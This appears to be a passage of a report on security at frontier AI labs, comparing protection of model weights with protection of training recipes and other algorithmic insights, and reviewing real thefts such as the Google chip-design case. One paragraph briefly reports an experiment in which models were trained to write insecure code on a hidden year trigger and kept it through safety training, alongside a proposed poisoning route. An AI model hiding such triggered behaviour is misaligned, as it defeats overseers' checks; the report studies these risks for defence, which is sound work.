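To make the 10 KB description as slow to steal as the weights, the company would have to lower the cap to 5 bytes a day, about one short word, and no research team could work under that limit. RAND's suggested allowance for researchers who run their own code next to the weights, 1 GB of output a month, would also slow the theft of the weights but not of the description. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take out a 1 TB model, but a 10 KB description would use a hundred-thousandth of a month's allowance.

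The cap protects a large raw dataset even better than it protects weights. It does little for source code, but few people could memorize 50,000 lines. A thief would therefore have to copy files, which might leave traces in the access logs. Anthropic also found that introducing limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which made it better at detecting intruders. That knowledge might help it notice someone copying a code repository, but probably wouldn't help it notice a secret described in a paragraph of an email.

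The 2,000-day figure is also a best case for the defender, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could shrink weights 16- to 100-fold with little loss of quality. RAND had advised companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size, and preferably less. It also warned that caps might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. The experts it consulted disagreed about caps even for weights. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use.

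*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a way to reduce that harm. Ordinary text compresses far better than weights do, so a company could compress what its models write and set a stricter cap without cutting off customers. The stricter cap helps protect weights, but a training recipe is also text and would compress just as well.

### The AI 2027 forecast's scale for secrets

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. The forecast proposes separate security scales for weights and algorithmic secrets, both using RAND's five classes of attacker. To reach a given weight security level, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its frontier weights in under two months.

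Secrets security levels, SSL1 to SSL5, depend on how many kilobytes leak. They cover the 10 KB of plain text or code that would hold the most useful things a company learned in the past month. A company reaches SSL3, for example, if it has a 95% chance of preventing an OC3 attacker from getting more than 1 KB of that.

This definition is precise but hard to apply, because nobody can reliably rank a month's findings until later experiments show which ones mattered. The best kilobyte, about 160 words, might be worth more than the rest of the 10 KB. The scale also counts only the latest month, though a rival who is a year behind might gain more from older secrets.

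Dean wrote that stealing secrets should take "around a million times" less bandwidth than stealing weights, citing 1 KB against 2 TB a month. But 2 TB is two billion times 1 KB. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, since a millionth of 2 TB is only 2 MB, which would take minutes to send out under a 1 GB daily cap.

Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights in December 2024 and that Google might be at level 3. The main reason for the level 2 rating was that about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights. In the forecast, the leading US company reaches level 3 in 2026, level 4 in 2027 after China steals one of its models, and level 5 around the end of that year with extensive government help.

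Dean expected secrets to be protected later, with US companies probably unable to stop an OC3 attacker from stealing them in 2026 and the leading company reaching SSL5 only in 2028. About 1,000 of that company's employees had broad access to algorithmic insights at the start, a number Dean expected to grow to 2,000 in 2026, then fall to 200 in 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year. The reduction in access depends on AI taking over research work, which would let the company keep most of its staff away from new findings. If automation comes more slowly, more people will need to know the secrets, and SSL5 will be harder to reach.

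Security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2026, already allow a test of one of these predictions, Dean's date for level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the finding as at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below it. Dean's date was therefore about right or slightly early. The reviews used RAND's scale for weights, so they do not test the dates for secrets.

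### How many people know

Dean's staff numbers matter because each person who knows a secret could leak it. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of being compromised, meaning that they are a spy or are leaking under pressure, then the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nevo used the same calculation for fifty employees with access to weights.

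Dean starts with a 0.5% share of spies, roughly the share among the top 1,000 people in the American atomic bomb project, and raises it to 1% in 2026. The table also includes a more optimistic share of 0.1%.

| Share compromised | 10 people | 100 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% | Over 99% |

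If 0.5% of people are compromised, which is Dean's starting figure, a company with 1,000 people who know its secrets almost certainly has a leak, and one with 100 has about a 39% chance of one. Even 100 is too many for Dean's standard, which requires a 95% chance of having no compromised people if one is enough to leak more than 1 KB. To meet it, the company could share its most important findings with only ten people, or keep 100 and reduce the compromised share to about 1 in 2,000. Dean thinks a spy would probably remain among 200 people. The forecast reaches SSL5 by assuming that this spy loses access in the cut to 100 and that the company then spends several months moving its researchers, isolating its networks and having AI systems watch for leaks.

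These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 0.5% comes from a single historical case, and a fivefold change in it moves the result for 100 people between 10% and 39%.

Compromises may also not be independent, because one recruiter or spy can bring in others. Suppose a group of 1,000 people has an average of five compromised members. The chance that it has at least one is over 99% if they are compromised independently, but only about 63% if they always come in rings of five, because the average number of rings is then one.

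The formula also treats compromise as random, whereas a foreign intelligence service chooses whom to approach. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of Strider, an intelligence company, believes spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. A service that needs only one source might put all its effort into the 100 people who know the most. Cutting access from 1,000 people to those 100 would then reduce the risk by less than the table suggests, although it would let the company vet and watch them much more closely.

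The risk that a secret leaks depends on how many people know it. If a company with 1,000 researchers divided its work so that only 50 knew each major technique, a single spy would learn only a small part of the company's secrets. If each researcher had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the company would still almost certainly have one, but the chance that any given technique had leaked would be 22%.

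The same arithmetic applies to people with access to weights, but a compromised employee still has to get a huge file past the interface and the cap, whereas an employee who knows a short secret already has everything the attacker wants.

### The cheapest route to a capability

An attacker usually wants a model's capabilities, and stealing its weights is only one way to get them. The attacker could also steal the training recipe and train a similar model, distil the original using its outputs, or reinvent the techniques. If attackers take whichever route requires the least money, time and risk, making one route harder helps only until another is easier.

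RAND makes a similar point about the ways to reach a weight file. Better protection against hacking does not make up for weak protection against bribery or break-ins, and a company that guards its main copy perfectly can still lose the model through a forgotten copy. The argument that attackers take the easiest route extends this point to capabilities they can get without accessing the file.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stealing the weights would cost an attacker $5 million, while stealing the recipe would cost $1 million and training a model with it another $100 million. The attacker steals the weights. If the company raises the cost of that theft to $50 million, the attacker has to pay ten times as much, so the company's money was well spent. If the company then raises it to $1 billion, the attacker switches to the recipe and pays $101 million. Most of the second increase is therefore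 wasted on this attacker, and the company would do better to start protecting the recipe.

An attacker who can't train a frontier model doesn't have this choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. A terrorist group or criminal gang with a budget of $1 million lacks all of these, but it could rent enough chips to run a stolen model. Against such groups, anything that makes weights harder to steal helps, and a scale that applies only to weights covers most of the danger.

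Rival AI developers, and states that have such developers, can use a stolen training recipe to build a model of their own. RAND's attacker classes don't reliably identify these attackers, because each class's budget covers the theft but not what the thief can spend afterwards. OC3 includes industrial spies whose employer may already own a large data centre, while some intelligence agencies in OC4 belong to countries with too few chips to train a frontier model.

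Spending by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives an idea of what the route requires. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of its V3 model, not counting earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that its total spending on hardware was well over $500 million. A thief with a complete recipe could skip many of the experiments and might find the final run affordable, but would still need access to a large cluster of chips and people who could keep it running.

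This barrier has two exceptions. Techniques for post-training, or for getting better results from a finished model, are often cheap to apply, so a small team could use a stolen technique to improve a model with public weights. A thief who can't use a recipe can also sell it to someone who can.

Competitors can distill a model without stealing files or documents, and they are already doing so. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied from. We would expect this if attackers take the cheapest route, but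 it doesn't show that better protection of weights led them to distill models. The companies might have chosen distillation anyway because it is easy.

The invented numbers make the argument look stronger than it is, because the routes give an attacker different things. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. Stolen weights are useful immediately but provide only one model, whereas a recipe takes months to use and can also help with later models. Reinvention may take weeks or years, depending on the technique. A state that urgently needs a particular unreleased model might therefore pay far more for its weights than a recipe would cost. An attacker can also combine routes, for example by distilling a model and recruiting one of its developers.

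Weights still need protection. If they are the easiest target, protecting the recipe first does nothing to stop an attacker who wants a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That choice makes sense if the company is mainly worried about groups that can't train models, but less sense if it is worried about a rival with plenty of chips, which could try to steal the insights instead.

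### Where weights and secrets overlap

Weights and algorithmic secrets overlap, so stealing one can expose some of the other. A weight file is an ordered set of large tables of numbers, and the number and dimensions of those tables reflect the network's architecture. A novel architecture is an algorithmic secret, and strong protection for it does little good if the weights are easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting insights as an addition to protecting weights.

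Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". A thief can't easily tell from the weights which data the developer discarded, how it scheduled the training or which experiments failed.

Banerjee describes an exception. If a company trains a model on its internal documents, the model may learn the secrets in them, and a thief who stole the model could extract them by asking it questions. The same could happen with a model that keeps learning while the company's researchers use it. A commenter on Banerjee's essay doubted that current frontier models are trained on such material. But a company might want to train a model this way for internal use, since an assistant that knew its code and past experiments would be more helpful to its researchers.

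Such a model would also weaken the defences that work best for weights. People who can't copy the weights file through a text-only interface could still ask about a training method and read the answer, which would fit easily under any practical cap on outgoing data. Every employee who could use the assistant might then learn techniques the company had meant to restrict to a few teams.

Secrets may also leak during a theft of weights because both are on the same company's systems. Banerjee thinks that an attacker capable of stealing the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. That seems plausible for an intruder who has spent months in the company's network, since code and documents usually have weaker protection than the weights. Someone who has stolen secrets is much less likely to have taken the weights as well, because a person can learn a secret from a colleague without access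 to the servers that hold the weights.

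## What security experts concluded about protecting algorithmic insights

The security experts RAND consulted concluded that algorithmic insights need more protection than the security levels for model weights provide, mainly because people can see, hear and remember these insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used this advice to build a scale of five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which RAND published in July 2026. Each level adds measures to the weight level with the same number. The lower levels cost little, but the top two would change how a company does research, and the experts disagreed about whether the benefits justify the change.

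### How the study worked

The study extends RAND's 2024 work on weights. Nevo, who led that work, is one of the study's six authors. The main source was a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten through written worksheets. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews and searched the literature for evidence of real attacks. They later asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, to point out gaps and mistakes in the draft.

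Most of the twenty experts were security specialists. Four worked in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and two in managing security products. Three specialized in attacks that work through people, which intelligence agencies call human intelligence. The other four specialized in supply chains, radio-based attacks, AI research and AI safety, one in each.

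According to the chapter on methods, the experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether an attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and calculated "gap scores", which compare what attackers can do with how well the defences at a given level would hold up. A draft level was too weak if the gap favoured the attacker and stricter than necessary if it favoured the defender.

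The insight levels from this process are lists of security measures, whereas Dean's secrets security levels limit how many kilobytes may leak. A company can check whether it has a measure in place without first deciding which of its findings are most valuable.

### What counts as an insight

The study's definition of an algorithmic insight takes in any new know-how that makes AI systems noticeably better, cheaper or easier to deploy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights into three groups by when a developer uses them:

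- Training insights include new architectures, better ways to adjust the weights, and methods for cleaning data. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is the best-known example.
- Post-training insights improve a base model, usually at low cost. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.
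- Deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable. For example, a small model can draft text quickly while a large one checks it.

The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it. It excludes computing power, weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own private software. The workshop experts also discussed the value of knowing what doesn't work. A list of failed experiments could save a rival months of work, even though it contains no technique to copy.

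How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need access to it, and whether it is held in a document, a code repository, an expert's memory or some other medium. It also depends on observability, meaning how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, but anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could see the basic idea.

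An attacker also wants an insight more if it works on many kinds of model rather than a single design, and less if rivals will soon discover it for themselves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants pointed out that the transformer's central mechanism is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company therefore can't assume that its most important techniques are too complicated to steal.

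### How attackers could get insights

The study lists 44 methods of attack. Thirty-eight come from the weights report, since someone who can break into a server or bribe an employee can use that access to steal insights too. The other six are new:

- Former employees may share what they remember, sometimes without realizing that it is confidential.
- In elicitation, an attacker steers a friendly conversation towards a sensitive subject so that the other person reveals more than they intended.
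- External surveillance means watching or listening from outside the building.
- Internal surveillance uses recording devices hidden inside it.
- Shoulder surfing means reading someone's screen or papers in person.
- An attacker could also corrupt training data so that a model later copies sensitive information to a less secure place.

The first five depend on a person's ability to remember, say or display an insight. They had no place in a study of weights because nobody could read a terabyte of numbers off a screen. For shoulder surfing, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which security testers obtained sensitive information by looking in 91% of attempts. About half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The result shows how exposed offices are, but the testers were after any kind of sensitive information, so it doesn't measure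 how often someone could recognize a useful training method.

The evidence for the sixth method is weaker. Security staff at frontier AI companies told the researchers they worry about it, and the study cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can hide a harmful behaviour until something triggers it, but not that an outsider could plant such a behaviour through training data or that the model would find and copy a company's secrets.

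#### Why human sources came first

Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as their top concern. This includes bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a trained agent in a job, elicitation, and getting information from former employees. Frontier AI researchers are a small community who often meet at conferences, and their profession values open discussion, so a stranger who asks technical questions does not seem suspicious. Researchers may also find it hard to tell which details are confidential and which the company would willingly publish.

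Many of the ways people leak information don't require disloyalty. An employee can accidentally reveal something in a conference talk or over dinner, and software that monitors for unusual file access would not detect it. The experts therefore thought technical controls alone could not solve the problem.

Ordinary security failures also matter more for insights than for weights. An intruder may not need to reach the servers, because a researcher may have local copies of code, notebooks and draft papers, and colleagues may have discussed the work in email or chat. People also work at home, in shared offices and on trips, where a company has little control over who is nearby.

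AI tools can also cause leaks. A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may show programmers code they don't have permission to open. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, that let attackers extract code from other people's private repositories.

#### What amateurs could do

The experts considered several methods feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These include using exposed passwords or badly configured systems, tricking employees, learning from former staff, and tampering with open-source software that a company uses. Such methods take little skill because they rely mostly on the defender's mistakes. The study repeats a figure from the weights report that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected password or key.

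Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that each rated method is a single technique and that a real attacker usually has to combine several, so these ratings do not mean that an amateur could steal a frontier training recipe. An amateur who found a working password would still need to locate the right files, understand them and get them out unnoticed. The ratings do suggest that a company that is careless about basic security would gain little from expensive defences against spies.

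The skill needed to attack a supply chain can vary greatly. Tampering with software scored highly for every class of attacker because AI developers rely on a lot of open-source code. Tampering with hardware was much harder for the two weakest classes, who lack access to factories and shipments.

### What each insight level adds

The insight levels are cumulative. The overview lists 4 new or substantially changed measures at ISL1, 18 at ISL2, 37 at ISL3, 39 at ISL4 and 10 at ISL5. The number of measures at a level doesn't reflect the burden, since the 10 at ISL5 are the most disruptive.

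**ISL1** is meant to stop amateurs. Most of its measures, such as strong login checks and encryption, are already in the first security level for model weights. ISL1 also involves keeping experimental models off the public internet, monitoring laptops and networks for intruders, and blocking macros, small programs in office documents that often carry malicious software. The detailed list adds non-disclosure agreements that explicitly cover insights. These measures have little effect on daily work.

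ISL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals. At the second security level for weights, a company moves all weights off laptops. Under ISL2, some insights will still be on laptops, so the company encrypts the laptops, manages them centrally and can wipe them remotely. Staff may not send sensitive insights through personal email or unapproved messaging apps. They also learn how spies might approach them, and those who leave go through a formal exit process.

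ISL2 also limits the use of sensitive documents as training data. A model trained on them should run only inside the same security boundary as the documents. This reduces the risk that customers will extract secrets from a model, but it does not address the case Banerjee described, in which a thief steals an internal model and questions it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the costs of ISL2 are low compared with its benefits, and that many developers may already have taken these steps.

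**ISL3** is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The company labels documents by sensitivity, and its software keeps labelled files out of unapproved places. Staff may not use personal devices or USB drives for AI research, and the company restricts screenshots, printing and copying text. It screens new employees, watches for unusual behaviour and randomly checks desks and devices. Build systems assemble the sensitive parts of a program only when a job needs them, then restrict access to the result, so fewer complete copies exist.

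Employees would notice these constraints. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security-conscious defence contractors and other regulated businesses already work under similar ones, and frontier developers could probably start adopting them now.

**ISL4** is meant to stop standard operations by leading states, and at this level the company's controls start to extend to employees' lives outside work. Employees need approval for international travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews publications and social media posts that might involve sensitive subjects. To detect insider risks, it combines door logs and travel records with the content of communications. People in the most privileged roles must take vacations, partly so that whoever covers for them might notice something wrong.

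Sensitive areas of the office also have no Wi-Fi. People leave personal devices outside and are searched when they exit. The most sensitive conversations happen in soundproof rooms, and shielding blocks radio signals from important equipment. Staff may work remotely only from approved fixed offices. They can't use coding assistants that send data to outside companies, although a frontier developer could run its own model instead.

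One ISL4 measure is to give each person or group its own slightly altered version of a training recipe or setting. If an altered version turns up elsewhere, the company can tell where the leak came from. The company would also have to manage the risk that its own researchers might build on an altered version, which the study doesn't discuss.

Most of the burden of protecting algorithmic insights falls on anyone who knows a sensitive one, whereas at the fourth security level for weights, much of it falls on the machines that hold the weights and the relatively few people who work with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. They advise companies that might need ISL4 to start early on buildings and staff vetting, which take a long time.

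**ISL5** is meant to have a plausible chance of withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. People may discuss the most sensitive insights only in approved secure areas and may not work on them remotely. The company restricts travel and may require staff to live on or next to the site. Its buildings meet the standards that American intelligence agencies use for highly classified work. The rules still apply when systems fail, even if work has to stop.

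The company also restricts certain insights to people with clearance from a single country, such as cleared US persons, and doesn't routinely share those insights with foreign staff. A company with an international research team would have to take many people off its most important projects. ISL5 would probably require government help and years of preparation.

### How compartmentalization tightens

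Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the "central organizing principle" of insight security. They illustrate it with an invented company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power than its rivals use. The training team knows the method. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the mix of data so she can decide which data to collect next.

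| Protection | What Dr. Chen receives | What keeps an intruder in her account from the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full recipe, posted in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | Nothing |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, from the training team's files | Nothing, although the company logs her messages |
| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | Limited access to the training team's files, and managers' judgement |
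| ISL3 | A summary that leaves out the techniques, sent through a logged channel | Automatic access controls, plus alerts about unusual transfers |
| ISL4 | A similar summary with a hidden marker unique to her copy, after two people approve | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | A similar summary on a storage device, handed over under a two-person rule | Separate buildings and no network connection |

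What Dr. Chen knows changes most at ISL2, when she stops receiving the recipe. This is also one of the cheapest changes, because it depends on managers asking what a colleague needs before they share anything. At higher levels she gets much the same information, and the company spends its money making the boundary harder to cross.

At ISL3, the training team has the codeword ALPINE and Dr. Chen's team has SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. The system raises an alert about a transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT because it is the first. An employee who tried to collect pieces of the recipe from several teams would leave a similar trail.

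At ISL4, the operating system tracks any document Dr. Chen writes from the summary and applies the summary's export restrictions to it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may not see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer and a security officer reviews it. If the answer raises another question, she presumably has to start again.

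Strict compartments force an attacker to mount a separate operation against each one. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that control of every SUMMIT server at ISL4 "yields nothing about ALPINE", because the intruder would still find Dr. Chen's summary. Knowing which data makes a recipe efficient could be a valuable insight, and each answer shared across a boundary adds to what the receiving team must protect.

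The example also favors compartmentalization, because Dr. Chen knows what to ask and somebody can answer without revealing the recipe. Research often depends on questions that nobody has thought of yet. If a certain kind of data interacted badly with a certain training setting, both teams might miss it, since each would see only half of the evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem at ISL5, saying that the ban on working in several top compartments is especially difficult for AI research.

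The experts leave each company to decide where its boundaries go. A company might separate architecture from data processing, prototypes from finished systems, or current methods from future plans. It might also isolate techniques specific to dangerous abilities. The choice largely determines how much the boundaries disrupt work, since one between two teams that rarely talk has little effect, while one through the middle of a project could slow it down every day.

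### Where the experts disagreed

The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels, the importance of compartmentalization, and the danger from insiders and spies. As in the weights study, they disagreed more about the higher levels.

Experts disagreed about physical security measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought they were essential against states. Each group may have been generalizing from the attackers it knew best, since companies rarely face hidden microphones and intelligence agencies have dealt with them for decades. The disagreement matters more for insights than for weights because a microphone can record people discussing a technique but can't copy a model's weights.

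The other dispute was over whether algorithmic insights were valuable enough to justify the productivity lost to strong security. Neither side denied that strong security would disrupt work or that states could get past weaker defences. Better information about attacks would not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how much a rival would gain from a particular theft. The study does not estimate that gain.

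### How far to trust the findings

The panel was well suited to judging how someone might steal an insight, but less suited to judging which insights matter or how much the restrictions would slow research. Only one of the twenty participants was listed under AI research and one under AI safety. By contrast, for its study of weights, RAND (2024) interviewed six senior employees of frontier AI companies who worked outside security and four independent experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations. Comments from the Frontier Model Forum may have partly made up for this difference, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say who commented or what changed as a result.

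The report also omits the full feasibility scores and the gap scores that helped set the levels. The chapter on threats refers readers to an appendix for the feasibility scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalization, and the report contains no table of scores. RAND's weights study gave an average score for each method and each class of attacker. The newer study shows that human intelligence ranked first, but not by how much or whether the experts agreed on the order.

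The meaning of a high score is also unclear, because two chapters describe the scoring differently. The methods chapter says the researchers converted yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale, while the chapter on threats says experts rated each attack method from 1 to 5. If the methods chapter is right, a score near 5 means that nearly all the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would be easy or would usually succeed. An attack that every expert considered barely possible could score higher than one that most considered easy and a few considered impossible.

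The ratings predate the network attacks in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute. A model with its safeguards off solved the study's hardest test in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Any rating that assumed a weak attacker would lack hacking skill is therefore probably too low now. The ratings for careless conversations and former employees should have changed less.

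Nobody has tested whether the levels would stop the attackers they are meant to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the benchmarks as a rough centre of expert opinion and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. Their lists also need some editing. For example, the overview introduces formal lists of who may enter each compartment at ISL2, but the detailed version introduces them at ISL3, and a company trying to show it had reached ISL2 would need to know which was right.

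The study deliberately does not estimate the harm from any theft, which is its most important omission. It also takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret or publish. It gives the example of someone stealing the core techniques of RLHF before their publication. The thief would not have gained a working model, but could have made every later language model they trained much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights may be more valuable strategically than any single model. That is plausible, but the example has no figure for the size of the advantage or for how long it would have lasted before others found the same method.

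The study therefore supports the claim that if a company wants to keep a particular insight from a particular class of attacker, it needs more than the security level designed to protect model weights from that attacker. It can't show that companies ought to want this. The evidence that more protection is needed is strong at the lower levels, where the experts agreed and the added measures are standard practice in other industries. It is weaker at the top, where it depends on a few specialists' judgement of what leading states would do.

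### What the two scales leave out

Neither RAND scale covers raw training data, although the 2026 study covers methods for choosing and cleaning it. A company that spent heavily on licensed text or commissioned expert answers therefore has no RAND level to aim for in protecting them. Many of the measures would protect such data anyway, but limits on the volume of outgoing data would do little for a small set of expensive expert answers.

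The line between data and insight is also unclear. The study's examples of insights include The Pile, a public 800 GB collection of text for training language models. The choice of sources is know-how, and anyone who has the data can see much of it. A thief who stole a carefully prepared dataset might therefore learn part of how it was made, even if the company protected the document describing the method.

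Sabotage is another gap, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concentrate on theft and leaks. An intruder could do serious damage by altering a training recipe without copying it, but the insight levels would address this only where a measure against theft or leaks also happened to block tampering.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may also reasonably combine the fourth level for weights with the second for insights. The reverse would not make sense on their scale, because ISL4 includes the measures for the fourth weight level. A company with the stronger level for weights would defend them against a leading state's standard operations, but would protect its training recipe mainly through encrypted laptops, staff training and managers' discretion. A dishonest researcher on the training team could take the recipe without defeating any of the stronger defences around the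 weights. Outsiders could not tell this from the company's weight level, which is the one that policies and laws usually refer to.

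## Recorded thefts, leaks and staff departures

The best-documented thefts and alleged thefts from AI developers involved chip designs, source code and research discussions, taken by routes that defences around model weights don't cover. The best-known leaks of weights involved files that a developer had already given to outsiders. The public record gives much better evidence of how secrets get out than of what anyone gained from them.

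| Case | Asset | Route | Outcome | Lowest level with a measure against the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips and data centres, and the software that runs them | An engineer copied text into a notes app and uploaded it to a personal account | Theft convictions, now under appeal; almost a year in prison | ISL3 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | A hacker got into an internal forum | OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public | ISL1 for the break-in, ISL2 for what the forum held |
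| xAI, 2025 | Source code | An engineer allegedly uploaded it to a personal account | Court order against the engineer; suit against OpenAI dismissed | ISL3 |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Someone reposted files that Meta had shared with researchers | Anyone could download the model | WSL3, if Meta had kept every copy itself |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee posted a copy | Anyone could download the model | WSL3, if Mistral had kept every copy itself |

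The last column compares each route with the measures RAND lists at each level, but a company with those measures might still have lost the asset.

### Google's chip and data-centre designs

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024. Prosecutors alleged that Ding began copying files on May 21, 2022. He pasted text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google's data loss prevention software did not detect the transfers.

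A few weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese company offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He spent the winter in China, where he met investors for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, which promised software for training large models. One of its documents mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

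Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his startup to investors in China. Google caught him through that presentation rather than his uploads, which had ended more than six months earlier. Prosecutors said he had asked a former intern to scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at work. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

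The government's final count was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. If a page holds about 3 KB of text, all 14,000 pages come to 42 MB, which could be uploaded in about an hour under a cap of 1 GB a day. Ding spread his uploads over nearly a year. PDFs are larger than plain text, but a limit meant to stop the theft of terabytes of weights would hardly have affected him.

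The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the trade secrets Ding took. They include the designs of Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and a network card for fast communication inside its supercomputers. They also include details of the software that lets the chips exchange data and makes thousands of them work as one machine. None of the trade secrets was a weight file. The software probably counts as an algorithmic insight under RAND's definition, because it makes training cheaper. The chip designs may not, since the definition excludes computing power. A company could therefore follow both RAND scales and still have no level to aim for in protecting its chip designs.

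#### Charges, verdict and sentence

A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, prosecutors raised this to 14 counts, with one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026, after an 11-day trial. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

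Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions on August 20, less than seven months after the verdict. The crime requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence of this was insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Timing was much of the problem, because the theft presented to the jury ended in April 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but there was no sign that he meant to give officials the secrets themselves.

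Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

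On October 19 the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor that runs programmes for startups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The government accuses the five of taking part in or supporting a significant theft of trade secrets. The sanctions are an administrative decision that no court has tested. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

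#### What might have stopped him

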